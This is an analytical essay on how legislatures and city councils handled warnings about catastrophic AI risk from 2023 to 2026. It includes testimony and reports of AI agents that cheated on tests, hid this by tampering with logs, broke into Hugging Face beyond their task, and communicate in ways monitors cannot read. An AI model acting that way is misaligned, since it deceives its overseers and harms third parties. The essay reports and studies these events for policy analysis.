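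Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, an elected watchdog, asked the companies which guardrail they would fight hardest and why. His office's press release, NYC Public Advocate (2026), adds that the question implied lawmakers should pursue that guardrail. This is almost exactly the trap that Bavelas and colleagues described. A company that names a guardrail tells the council what to pass, and a company that says it would fight none will have that answer quoted back at it when it opposes a bill.

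The company staff also talked about AI's potential benefits. Dwyer mentioned new cancer treatments, and the headline of *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (Edwards, 2026) accused the executives of bringing up diseases to evade the council's safety questions. If a witness did answer a question about losing control of AI by talking about cancer, that would be evasion but not displacement, since a cure for cancer is not a familiar harm. A coder would record the question as dropped. A company under pressure may prefer to talk about benefits rather than jobs, because benefits don't give the committee something new to complain about.

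### Whether "I don't know" was accurate

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant from records of how often pumps and valves fail. If Menin wanted that kind of figure, "I don't know" was the correct answer, and confidently giving a number would have been worse.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting any number on AI existential risk. Gold was responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Gold argues that most people will hear this as an expert's finding, although no one has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one.

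That is a good reason to explain what a number is based on, but a weak reason to withhold it. Menin might have been asking what the companies believed, which is easy to report. Dwyer's "I don't know" may have been entirely honest, but Dwyer could also have said that nobody has a measured figure, that experts' estimates run from far below 1% to more than 50%, and whether OpenAI had adopted an estimate of its own. That would have taken about fifteen seconds and told the council much more.

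Dwyer's claim that the number doesn't matter is partly right. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a company should behave the same way at 1% as at 20%. But the sceptical forecasters described earlier put the risk at 0.12%, and a company that agreed with them might reasonably carry on. The council therefore needed to know whether OpenAI thought the risk from its own work was above or below the level it would accept. Dwyer's reply doesn't reveal this, and Menin's demand for a precise figure may have made the question easier to avoid.

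The former employees were much more willing to state odds than the current ones, which fits the theory that witnesses avoid answers that could have bad consequences for them. This isn't strong evidence, since people who think an AI takeover is likely also have more reason to quit. One current employee, Hubinger, did publish an estimate. Hubinger may have been freer to do so than Dwyer because the estimate was a personal opinion, while the council would have treated anything Dwyer said as OpenAI's position.

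A company can also make "I don't know" a true answer by sending a witness who doesn't know. According to the job titles in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta all sent people who work on policy. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Graham was probably the best placed of the four witnesses to explain what their own company had and had not measured.

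### What limits evasion

The simplest protection against an evasive answer is a follow-up question, but repeating the same question may not be enough. In 1997 the BBC interviewer Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former home secretary, about a dozen times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. The repetition usefully made the evasion obvious to viewers, but Howard never said yes or no.

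Narrower questions are harder to evade. Menin could have asked Dwyer whether OpenAI believed the risk was above 1%, whether anyone at the company had written down an estimate, or whether it had made the "extremely strong case" for the model it was training at the time. Each can be answered yes or no. A member with five minutes has time for perhaps two of these questions, so it would help if the next member were willing to continue them. A committee could also borrow an idea from Rogers and Norton and display the question on a screen until the witness has finished answering.

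Written questions suit replies like Cahill's, because a witness who doesn't have a document to hand can send it later. They also remove the excuse of having misheard. But lawyers will probably draft the answers, and few reporters will read them. A committee can reduce this problem by setting a deadline and publishing each question alongside its answer, or on its own if none arrives.

Subpoenas help bring in reluctant witnesses. The council used them for Turner and Kokotajlo, though Coxon came voluntarily. But SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court. Sam Altman's reported refusal to attend a Senate hearing suggests that powerful witnesses can stay away in Washington too. Even a successful subpoena can't make a witness form an opinion. Subpoenas may be more useful for obtaining documents, because an internal risk assessment written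 before the hearing will show whether the company had an estimate.

Another witness can point out an evasion at once, without using up a member's next turn. Gary Marcus did this to Altman in May 2023, and Altman then said a little more. For this to work, the critic has to be on the same panel and know enough to recognise what is missing. A former employee is well suited to this. If Kokotajlo had been on the panel with Dwyer, a council member could have asked whether people at OpenAI discussed the odds among themselves and what numbers they used.

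## What happened in AI hearings from 2023 to 2026

Committees sometimes pursue warnings of catastrophe. Ten weeks after Senator Blumenthal turned Altman's old remark about extinction into a question about jobs, he chaired another AI hearing, where senators and witnesses spent much of the time on catastrophic risk. The subject hardly came up at a major Senate hearing in May 2025, but it returned in September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress called for action.

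The table gives the main tendency of each event, not of every exchange. "Kept" means that people discussed the catastrophe itself.

| Date | Event | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | House of Commons inquiry into AI governance | Kept |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing with Sam Altman | Displaced in one exchange, answered in another |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate hearing with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Kept |
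| 6 December 2023 | Closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" | Kept, as the announced subject |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate hearing with AI insiders | Kept, alongside familiar harms |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate hearing on "winning the AI race" | Largely neglected |
| 25 June 2025 | House hearing on AI and China | Kept in part |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Kept by the witnesses, often translated by senators |

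### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Blumenthal opened by saying that he could tell people about AI's benefits, but "what rivets their attention is the science fiction image" of a machine out of control. He mentioned human extinction, called the witnesses' accounts of the danger objective, and proposed an agency that would develop countermeasures against systems that resist being turned off. Then he added that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs" (Senate Judiciary Committee). He had replaced extinction with job loss in May, but this time he named both, which left the witnesses free to talk about either.

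Josh Hawley listed his priorities as "workers; kids; consumers; and national security". His nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI and become governments unto themselves. His priorities differed from the witnesses', but he stated them openly, so the witnesses could have argued with them.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, divided the risks into three groups. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already here. Misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and in the long term autonomous systems might threaten humanity. He spent his five minutes on misuse because he thought it was severe and near-term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that the tools would supply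 all the missing steps within two to three years.

He called this a grave threat to national security, which put the risk in more familiar terms but still included the mass deaths. A five-minute statement holds so little that even he, who had come to talk about catastrophe, left one of its two main kinds to his written testimony.

In spoken remarks recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Bengio listed the loss of control of superhuman AI among the more worrying future risks. He said that human-level AI, which he had once thought was decades or centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

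*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough idea of how much the two hearings differed. The writer had collected a handful of quotations about existential risk from the May hearing and planned to do the same for July, but found so many that the result was closer to a transcript. The writer was looking for such quotations and so wasn't a neutral counter, but had read both hearings with the same interest.

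The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the change. Altman had testified in May beside an IBM executive and a critic of current AI, while all three witnesses in July took catastrophic risk seriously. Low attendance may also have mattered. The official record lists only five senators at the July hearing, and Blumenthal said many were flying back to Washington that day. With fewer members waiting to ask questions, there is less pressure to change the subject every few minutes. Both factors could have changed the discussion even if no senator had become more worried about AI.

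### Closed doors, a mixed panel and a British inquiry

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums". Participants in the 6 December forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who thinks such fears are overblown, and a trade-union representative also took part.

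The event's title put catastrophe on the agenda, but there is no public transcript, so outsiders can't tell how often the discussion moved to something else. Even a meeting devoted to catastrophe can have little influence on the policy proposals that follow. The "roadmap" that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 included a chapter on safeguarding against AI risks, but it also had chapters on the workforce, elections, and privacy and liability, and its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation.

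The Senate's September 2024 hearing had a more mixed panel. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member then at Georgetown University; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, who advised a Californian group on technology and democracy. Toner told senators that some people inside the leading companies thought their work could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Harris's subject was closer to deepfakes and elections. A chair who invites a panel like this has already divided the time between catastrophic and familiar harms, so a senator who asks about elections is not necessarily changing the subject.

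The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in 2022. On 25 January 2023, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". The committee's interim report, published that August, listed twelve challenges for the government, with existential risk last, after bias, privacy, copyright and employment. The committee also asked for protections for national security in case the danger was real.

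Cohen's warning still appeared on the list seven months later, although coming last of twelve may well show a low priority. A written report makes it easier to keep such a warning, because a committee can add a heading about extinction without removing the one about jobs.

### China as a competing subject

On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Altman and senior executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) introduces them as urging a hands-off approach to AI, which it notes was a marked shift for Altman. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Two years earlier, he had proposed licences and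 safety tests to another Senate committee.

This hearing came closer to neglecting catastrophic risk than to displacing testimony about it. All four witnesses came from companies that profit from building AI quickly, and none had come to warn about extinction. The hearing's title also framed the problem as America possibly losing a race, which makes a safety test look like a delay and leaves the risk of skipping it outside the problem the committee set out to solve.

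Seven weeks later, though, loss of control came up at the House China committee's hearing on 25 June. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and announced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI out of the federal government. He then played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned about a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control.

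Other members went further. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the strategic surprise that could follow if AI automated AI research, and thezvi wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Moran got a real answer. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system. thezvi still complained about an obsession with beating China, while Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* was "cautiously optimistic". Both writers worry about AI catastrophe, so they may be quick to notice encouraging questions.

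Discussion of China did not simply displace discussion of catastrophic risk. Zhu's results on the recession suggest that this is because two issues compete less for attention when people see a connection between them. Here the connection is that a country racing to build powerful AI might lose control of it. Whether the two issues compete depends on whether a member makes that connection.

That same week, senators were fighting over a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for several years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, who led that effort, talked about children and musicians rather than extinction. But the vote left California free to pass a law that September requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Lawmakers worried about familiar harms can therefore end up protecting a law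 about catastrophic ones, even if nobody intends it.

### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 10,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

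Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told the Senate in September that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

The incident was a small example of what people who fear loss of control had predicted, since the agents pursued goals their makers had not given them and hid that they were doing so. It was also a kind of computer crime Congress already knew about, so legislators could treat it as either one.

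On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Coxon's post and the press coverage that followed prompted these calls, which several hearings had failed to do. No committee had invited Coxon to testify beforehand.

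The members proposed very different things:

- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Moran that would require a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut an AI system down.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, though some members privately worried that it would take subjects away from existing committees.

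Others rejected the warning. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." These responses answered the warning rather than displacing it, and Trump's post gave supporters of regulation a claim they could dispute.

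### The data-centre vote

The House had only a few working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections. Johnson used one of them for a bill about electricity for AI data centres, which the House passed by 417 votes to three on 16 September.

The bill would not do very much. State regulators would have to consider a standard under which data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but states would not have to adopt any rule. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reported that the bill's main sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, were both in close races for re-election. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reported a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about data centres' effect on energy prices. That same week, more than 100 Democrats had signed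 a letter asking Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress made progress on AI safeguards.

Roll Call notes that a House committee had approved the legislation on electricity bills in June, by 52 votes to none, before the break-in and before Coxon resigned. This timing makes the House vote an imperfect example of displacement, even though members had warned of extinction. Johnson brought forward a bill that was ready and that almost everybody could support, and no bill on catastrophic risk was in that position.

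Lack of time is not a sufficient explanation either. The House passed the bill under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, so it could have passed a second bill if two-thirds of members had agreed on one and Johnson had been willing to schedule it. Johnson wanted a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). In the Senate, OpenAI supported bipartisan talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

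Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled by 29 September. The participants failed to agree on a remedy, much as countries did over climate treaties in the 1990s.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing of 30 September

The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee normally handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Hawley chaired it and had invited Altman, who declined.

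Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, was one of five witnesses. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) gives his five-minute statement in full. His argument had four steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build superintelligence by automating AI research itself. Kokotajlo put the chance that this automation succeeds by the end of 2028 at about 50%.
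2. The companies would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would supervise them the way a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by AI.
3. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it. Developers may think they have fixed this when they have only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later".
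4. Such problems will become harder to notice, because AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking and so at covering their tracks.

Kokotajlo concluded that putting AI in charge of making AI was "a recipe for disaster", and that people might notice a failure too late. A sceptic could dispute his date for automated research, which was a personal guess, or argue that detection methods will improve too. But he gave senators specific claims to question and cited a recent event as evidence for the third step.

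Kokotajlo proposed requiring companies to disclose much more, since METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He also proposed that the government make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for this, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

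Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive people, called the recent incidents "warning shots". He argues in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that deception by AI is no longer confined to thought experiments. Reporters wrote that the senators' responses varied.

| Senator | Main subject | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | Making companies pay for damage by their agents | Translated |
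| Andy Kim (D) | Unreported incidents and the weakness of voluntary promises | Kept |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Federal tests for dangers including loss of control | Kept |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | China's likely attitude to rogue agents, and AI reasoning that people can't read | Kept |
| Gary Peters (D), Joni Ernst (R) | The danger of slowing down if China doesn't | Objection to the remedy |
| Rick Scott (R) | The threat from the Chinese Communist Party | Moved to China |
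| Ashley Moody (R) | Fraud and children, then disclosure and incident reports | Partly moved, partly translated |

Press reports leave out many questions and replies, so these labels are too rough for calculating a displacement rate. They still suggest that moving to a familiar harm was not the most common response. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) mentions fraud and harm to children only in connection with Moody, who also asked about the AI industry's transparency.

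### Liability as a translation

Hawley told the hearing that he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He compared AI agents to other products, arguing that if a company built one recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, the company should be responsible. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, planned a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack into other systems.

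Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law might not be enough because hacking laws usually require prosecutors to prove intent, and it is hard to say who intended an attack that an AI agent came up with. He recommended strict liability for injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove the company was careless.

Such a law could make companies watch their agents more closely, including during internal tests like the one in July. But the deterrent is weakest for the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it would lose no more money in an accident that would bankrupt it ten times over than in one that would bankrupt it once. Kokotajlo's proposal to limit computing power would apply before any damage occurred, so it wouldn't depend on a court.

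Hawley was open about his doubts, so his questions are better described as a deliberate recasting of the testimony than as evasion or misunderstanding. He kept the idea of an agent that acts against its maker's wishes but left out the possibility that nobody could stop it.

### The argument from China

Peters said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because a slowdown could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Both responded to the warning by claiming that the proposed remedy would fail or bring a danger of its own, which is a serious objection if falling behind China is itself very dangerous.

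It depends on two assumptions, one of which is that China would carry on regardless. Gallego doubted this and asked why a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. The question gave the witnesses a chance to discuss the assumption, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the Chinese government might still race ahead while tightly controlling ordinary users.

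The other assumption is that an American lead would make people safer. This is plausible if the main danger is a hostile government with powerful AI, but much less plausible if the danger is a system that no government controls, because Americans would be no safer for having built it. A senator who accepts both dangers could seek an agreement with China, or a slowdown short enough to preserve a lead.

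In Roll Call's account, Scott instead accused the Chinese Communist Party several times of wanting to destroy Americans' way of life, and argued that the country had to stay competitive. In these reported remarks, he raised a rival danger without explaining how it related to the witnesses' warning. A strict coder would not count this as displacement, because China is not a familiar harm in the way that fraud is. But the effect on the witness is much the same, which is a good reason to record China separately in any count.

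Gallego also got to the central problem quickly, with two short, specific questions that left little room for a change of subject. He asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that researchers had already seen it a year earlier. Gallego then asked how anyone could monitor such systems, and Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

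### Whether the incident helped

The break-in seems to have brought catastrophic risk into Senate discussions and shifted part of the discussion to cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn cited the break-in as evidence for loss of control. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, instead told senators how an attacker had used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

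In Monterrey, a person chose the target and AI made the attack faster, so better passwords were a good defence. At OpenAI, the agents went beyond their assigned task. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped that break-in, but the agents would still have been cheating and hiding it. A legislature that treated the two cases as the same problem could make utilities safer without addressing agents that deceive their makers.

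Hawley and Blumenthal connected the two in a letter to congressional leaders two weeks before the hearing. They wrote that swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such systems could damage computer networks, and asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme. The bill covers loss of control, so their cybersecurity argument also supported action on the larger danger. But the senators had introduced the bill in September 2025, long before the break-in gave them a better argument for it.

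The timing also makes it hard to attribute the rush of proposals to the incident alone. The break-in happened in July, and the proposals came after Coxon's post in September. Congress's usual August recess may explain part of the delay. Legislators may also have needed someone to tell them what the incident might lead to, and Coxon's warning might have had less effect without an incident to make it believable. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations.

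### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk by 4 December 2026, but the proposals before it were much more detailed than in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

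The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest and would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. Testing before internal use matters because the July agents escaped from an internal test.

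The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, which Kokotajlo had warned about nine weeks earlier. The draft includes the familiar remedy of making developers liable for their models' unintended actions, but keeps these measures aimed at catastrophe.

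The draft has weaknesses. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the automation it is supposed to control could happen before then. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, and the president can veto them.

The White House had also begun asking companies for some of the precautions recommended by people who feared an AI catastrophe, which Trump had called a hoax. In September he had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding", and by December a White House group had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

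### How well the explanations fit

Limited attention explains some of this record. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee because it would save the member's staff from learning about AI, a direct admission that expertise is scarce. But attention was not a fixed quantity, and hearings on other subjects did not stop anyone from drafting bills. In the week that the SAFE and MONITOR proposals appeared, members of both parties were also busy questioning Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a personal scandal and chips that had reached China. Those hearings may have taken most of the publicity.

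Availability explains the "Rogue AI" hearing well, since senators and witnesses kept returning to a case they could remember. It is a poor explanation of the July 2023 hearing, where senators discussed biological weapons and loss of control before anything like the Hugging Face break-in had happened. Remembered cases seem to make the subject easier to raise, but a committee can discuss it without them if it calls witnesses who will explain the danger.

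How members framed AI mattered most in the hearings of May 2025 and September 2026. Framing it as a race to win left little room for warnings about catastrophic risk, while framing it as a matter of liability for a dangerous product preserved part of them. The December proposals are some evidence that a familiar frame doesn't always produce a narrow law, but they are only proposals, and a narrower bill would be easier to pass.

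Understatement played a smaller role by 2026, but it hadn't vanished. Kokotajlo gave senators odds for automated research but none for catastrophe, and did not mention extinction in his five minutes. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stresses the need for factual information about what people have observed. That rule is sensible, but it also excludes anything that hasn't happened yet. The anonymous Democrat gave a reason for such caution, saying that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Yet Coxon, who was not cautious at all, prompted more proposals than any of the witnesses had.

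Evasive answers explain little of what happened in Congress. Altman openly opposed mandatory vetting in 2025 and stayed away in 2026. Johnson and Trump also said openly that they didn't want strict regulation, and together they could stop most bills regardless of what a committee had heard. Evasive answers mattered more before the New York City Council, where company staff could not say how large the risk was.

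## The opposite claim: that talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who study the harm AI does today argue the opposite, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from wrongful arrests, biased software and deepfake pornography, and that governments do less about these harms as a result. This claim of reverse displacement became common in the summer of 2023, soon after hundreds of scientists and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

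### What the critics say

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial against "doomsday" talk. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its two main reasons. According to the editorial, the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. The editorial also objected that the idea lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

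Timnit Gebru has called warnings of extinction a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

The linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on that paper, and Alex Hanna, research director at the institute Gebru founded, addressed policymakers in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They argued that company research papers "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and called machines going rogue a fantasy. The claim about rogue machines is harder to defend since OpenAI's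 agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the harms they listed are real whatever the risk of extinction. Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, objects to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). Suppose one law would certainly save 10,000 lives, and another would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the second law saves 8,000 lives on average, fewer than the first. If a trillion future people also count, it saves about a million, a hundred times as many as the first. Loi and colleagues conclude that no present harm can outweigh extinction risk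 once someone accepts this method.

They are right about the arithmetic, but many warnings don't depend on it. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades can ignore future generations and still consider that risk the most urgent problem.

Calling the subject a distraction also assumes that the danger is small. The philosopher Huw Price makes this objection to the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives" without the expertise to show that the chance was low enough. But Price's principle doesn't answer the factual part of the complaint, because a warning could be correct and still take time away from people whom AI is harming now.

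### Who gains from the warnings

The factual part of the claim has three premises: attention to AI is limited, talk of extinction takes some of the attention that present harms would otherwise get, and AI companies benefit from this shift. Blake Richards and three other researchers defended the first premise in Noema, arguing that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about what to pay attention to. The research on competing issues described earlier generally supports this premise, but the support is weaker for issues that people see as connected, as extinction and job loss may be.

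The premise about companies is the most disputed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to an executive who signs a warning and carries on as before, but it doesn't apply to Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job and shares at Anthropic in 2026, or to academics with no company to promote.

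Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps and tested each. They accept that investment boomed (funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion), but think ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry about extinction. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that executives in other industries are too, and that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. A company that frightened legislators on purpose would run a considerable risk of more regulation.

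Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not neutral. Some of its evidence is also weak. To show that companies don't direct attention to the future, it cites Google's chief executive calling biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", but a company can apologise for one product and still prefer to discuss distant dangers.

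A better reason for doubt is that companies have used both arguments. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems. Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful models when he testified in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed mandatory vetting and said much less about danger. A vague warning probably does a company little harm and makes its product sound powerful, whereas a specific one, such as a warning that models might escape during internal tests, makes regulators more likely to inspect the company.

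### Six Senate hearings

The most direct study of what senators heard is Leach's, which covers six hearings that Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach marked passages in 15 hours of testimony, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them by theme to find the ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

Speakers repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to lead it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open societies against the Chinese system.

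Leach concludes that these ideas pushed aside current harms, including automated scams against older people and environmental damage that falls disproportionately on Black communities. In Leach's account, senators discounted harms that had already happened because they expected larger benefits later, and they often dropped witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or stop climate change, but Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

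This is good evidence that the industry's view of AI was influential, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction crowded out present harms. None of the three ideas is a warning, and they also worked against people who feared catastrophe. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet when experts asked for a pause he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach treats this as a result of believing that AI is inevitable. A senator who believes that has little reason to slow AI down to protect either present or future victims.

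The paper's figures on who testified are inconsistent. In one place the total is 21 witnesses, but in another the figures are ten industry representatives out of 16 participants. Leach's own list has 21 names. Eight are labelled only "tech industry", and adding everyone with a joint or former industry role makes 13. That larger group mixes critics of the industry with its representatives, since it includes Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru.

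Leach also doesn't count topics, which makes it hard to check whether present harms were "pushed aside." Two of the six hearings, with eight of the 21 witnesses, were entirely about familiar harms, one on journalism and the other on election deepfakes. Senators may have handled these subjects badly, but a third of the hearings is a lot of time for harms said to have been pushed aside. Leach was looking for ideas that served the industry, and so was more likely to notice them than to notice a senator pressing a witness about scams.

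### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

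One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The political scientists started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

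Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The third asked all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that stayed statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

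| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
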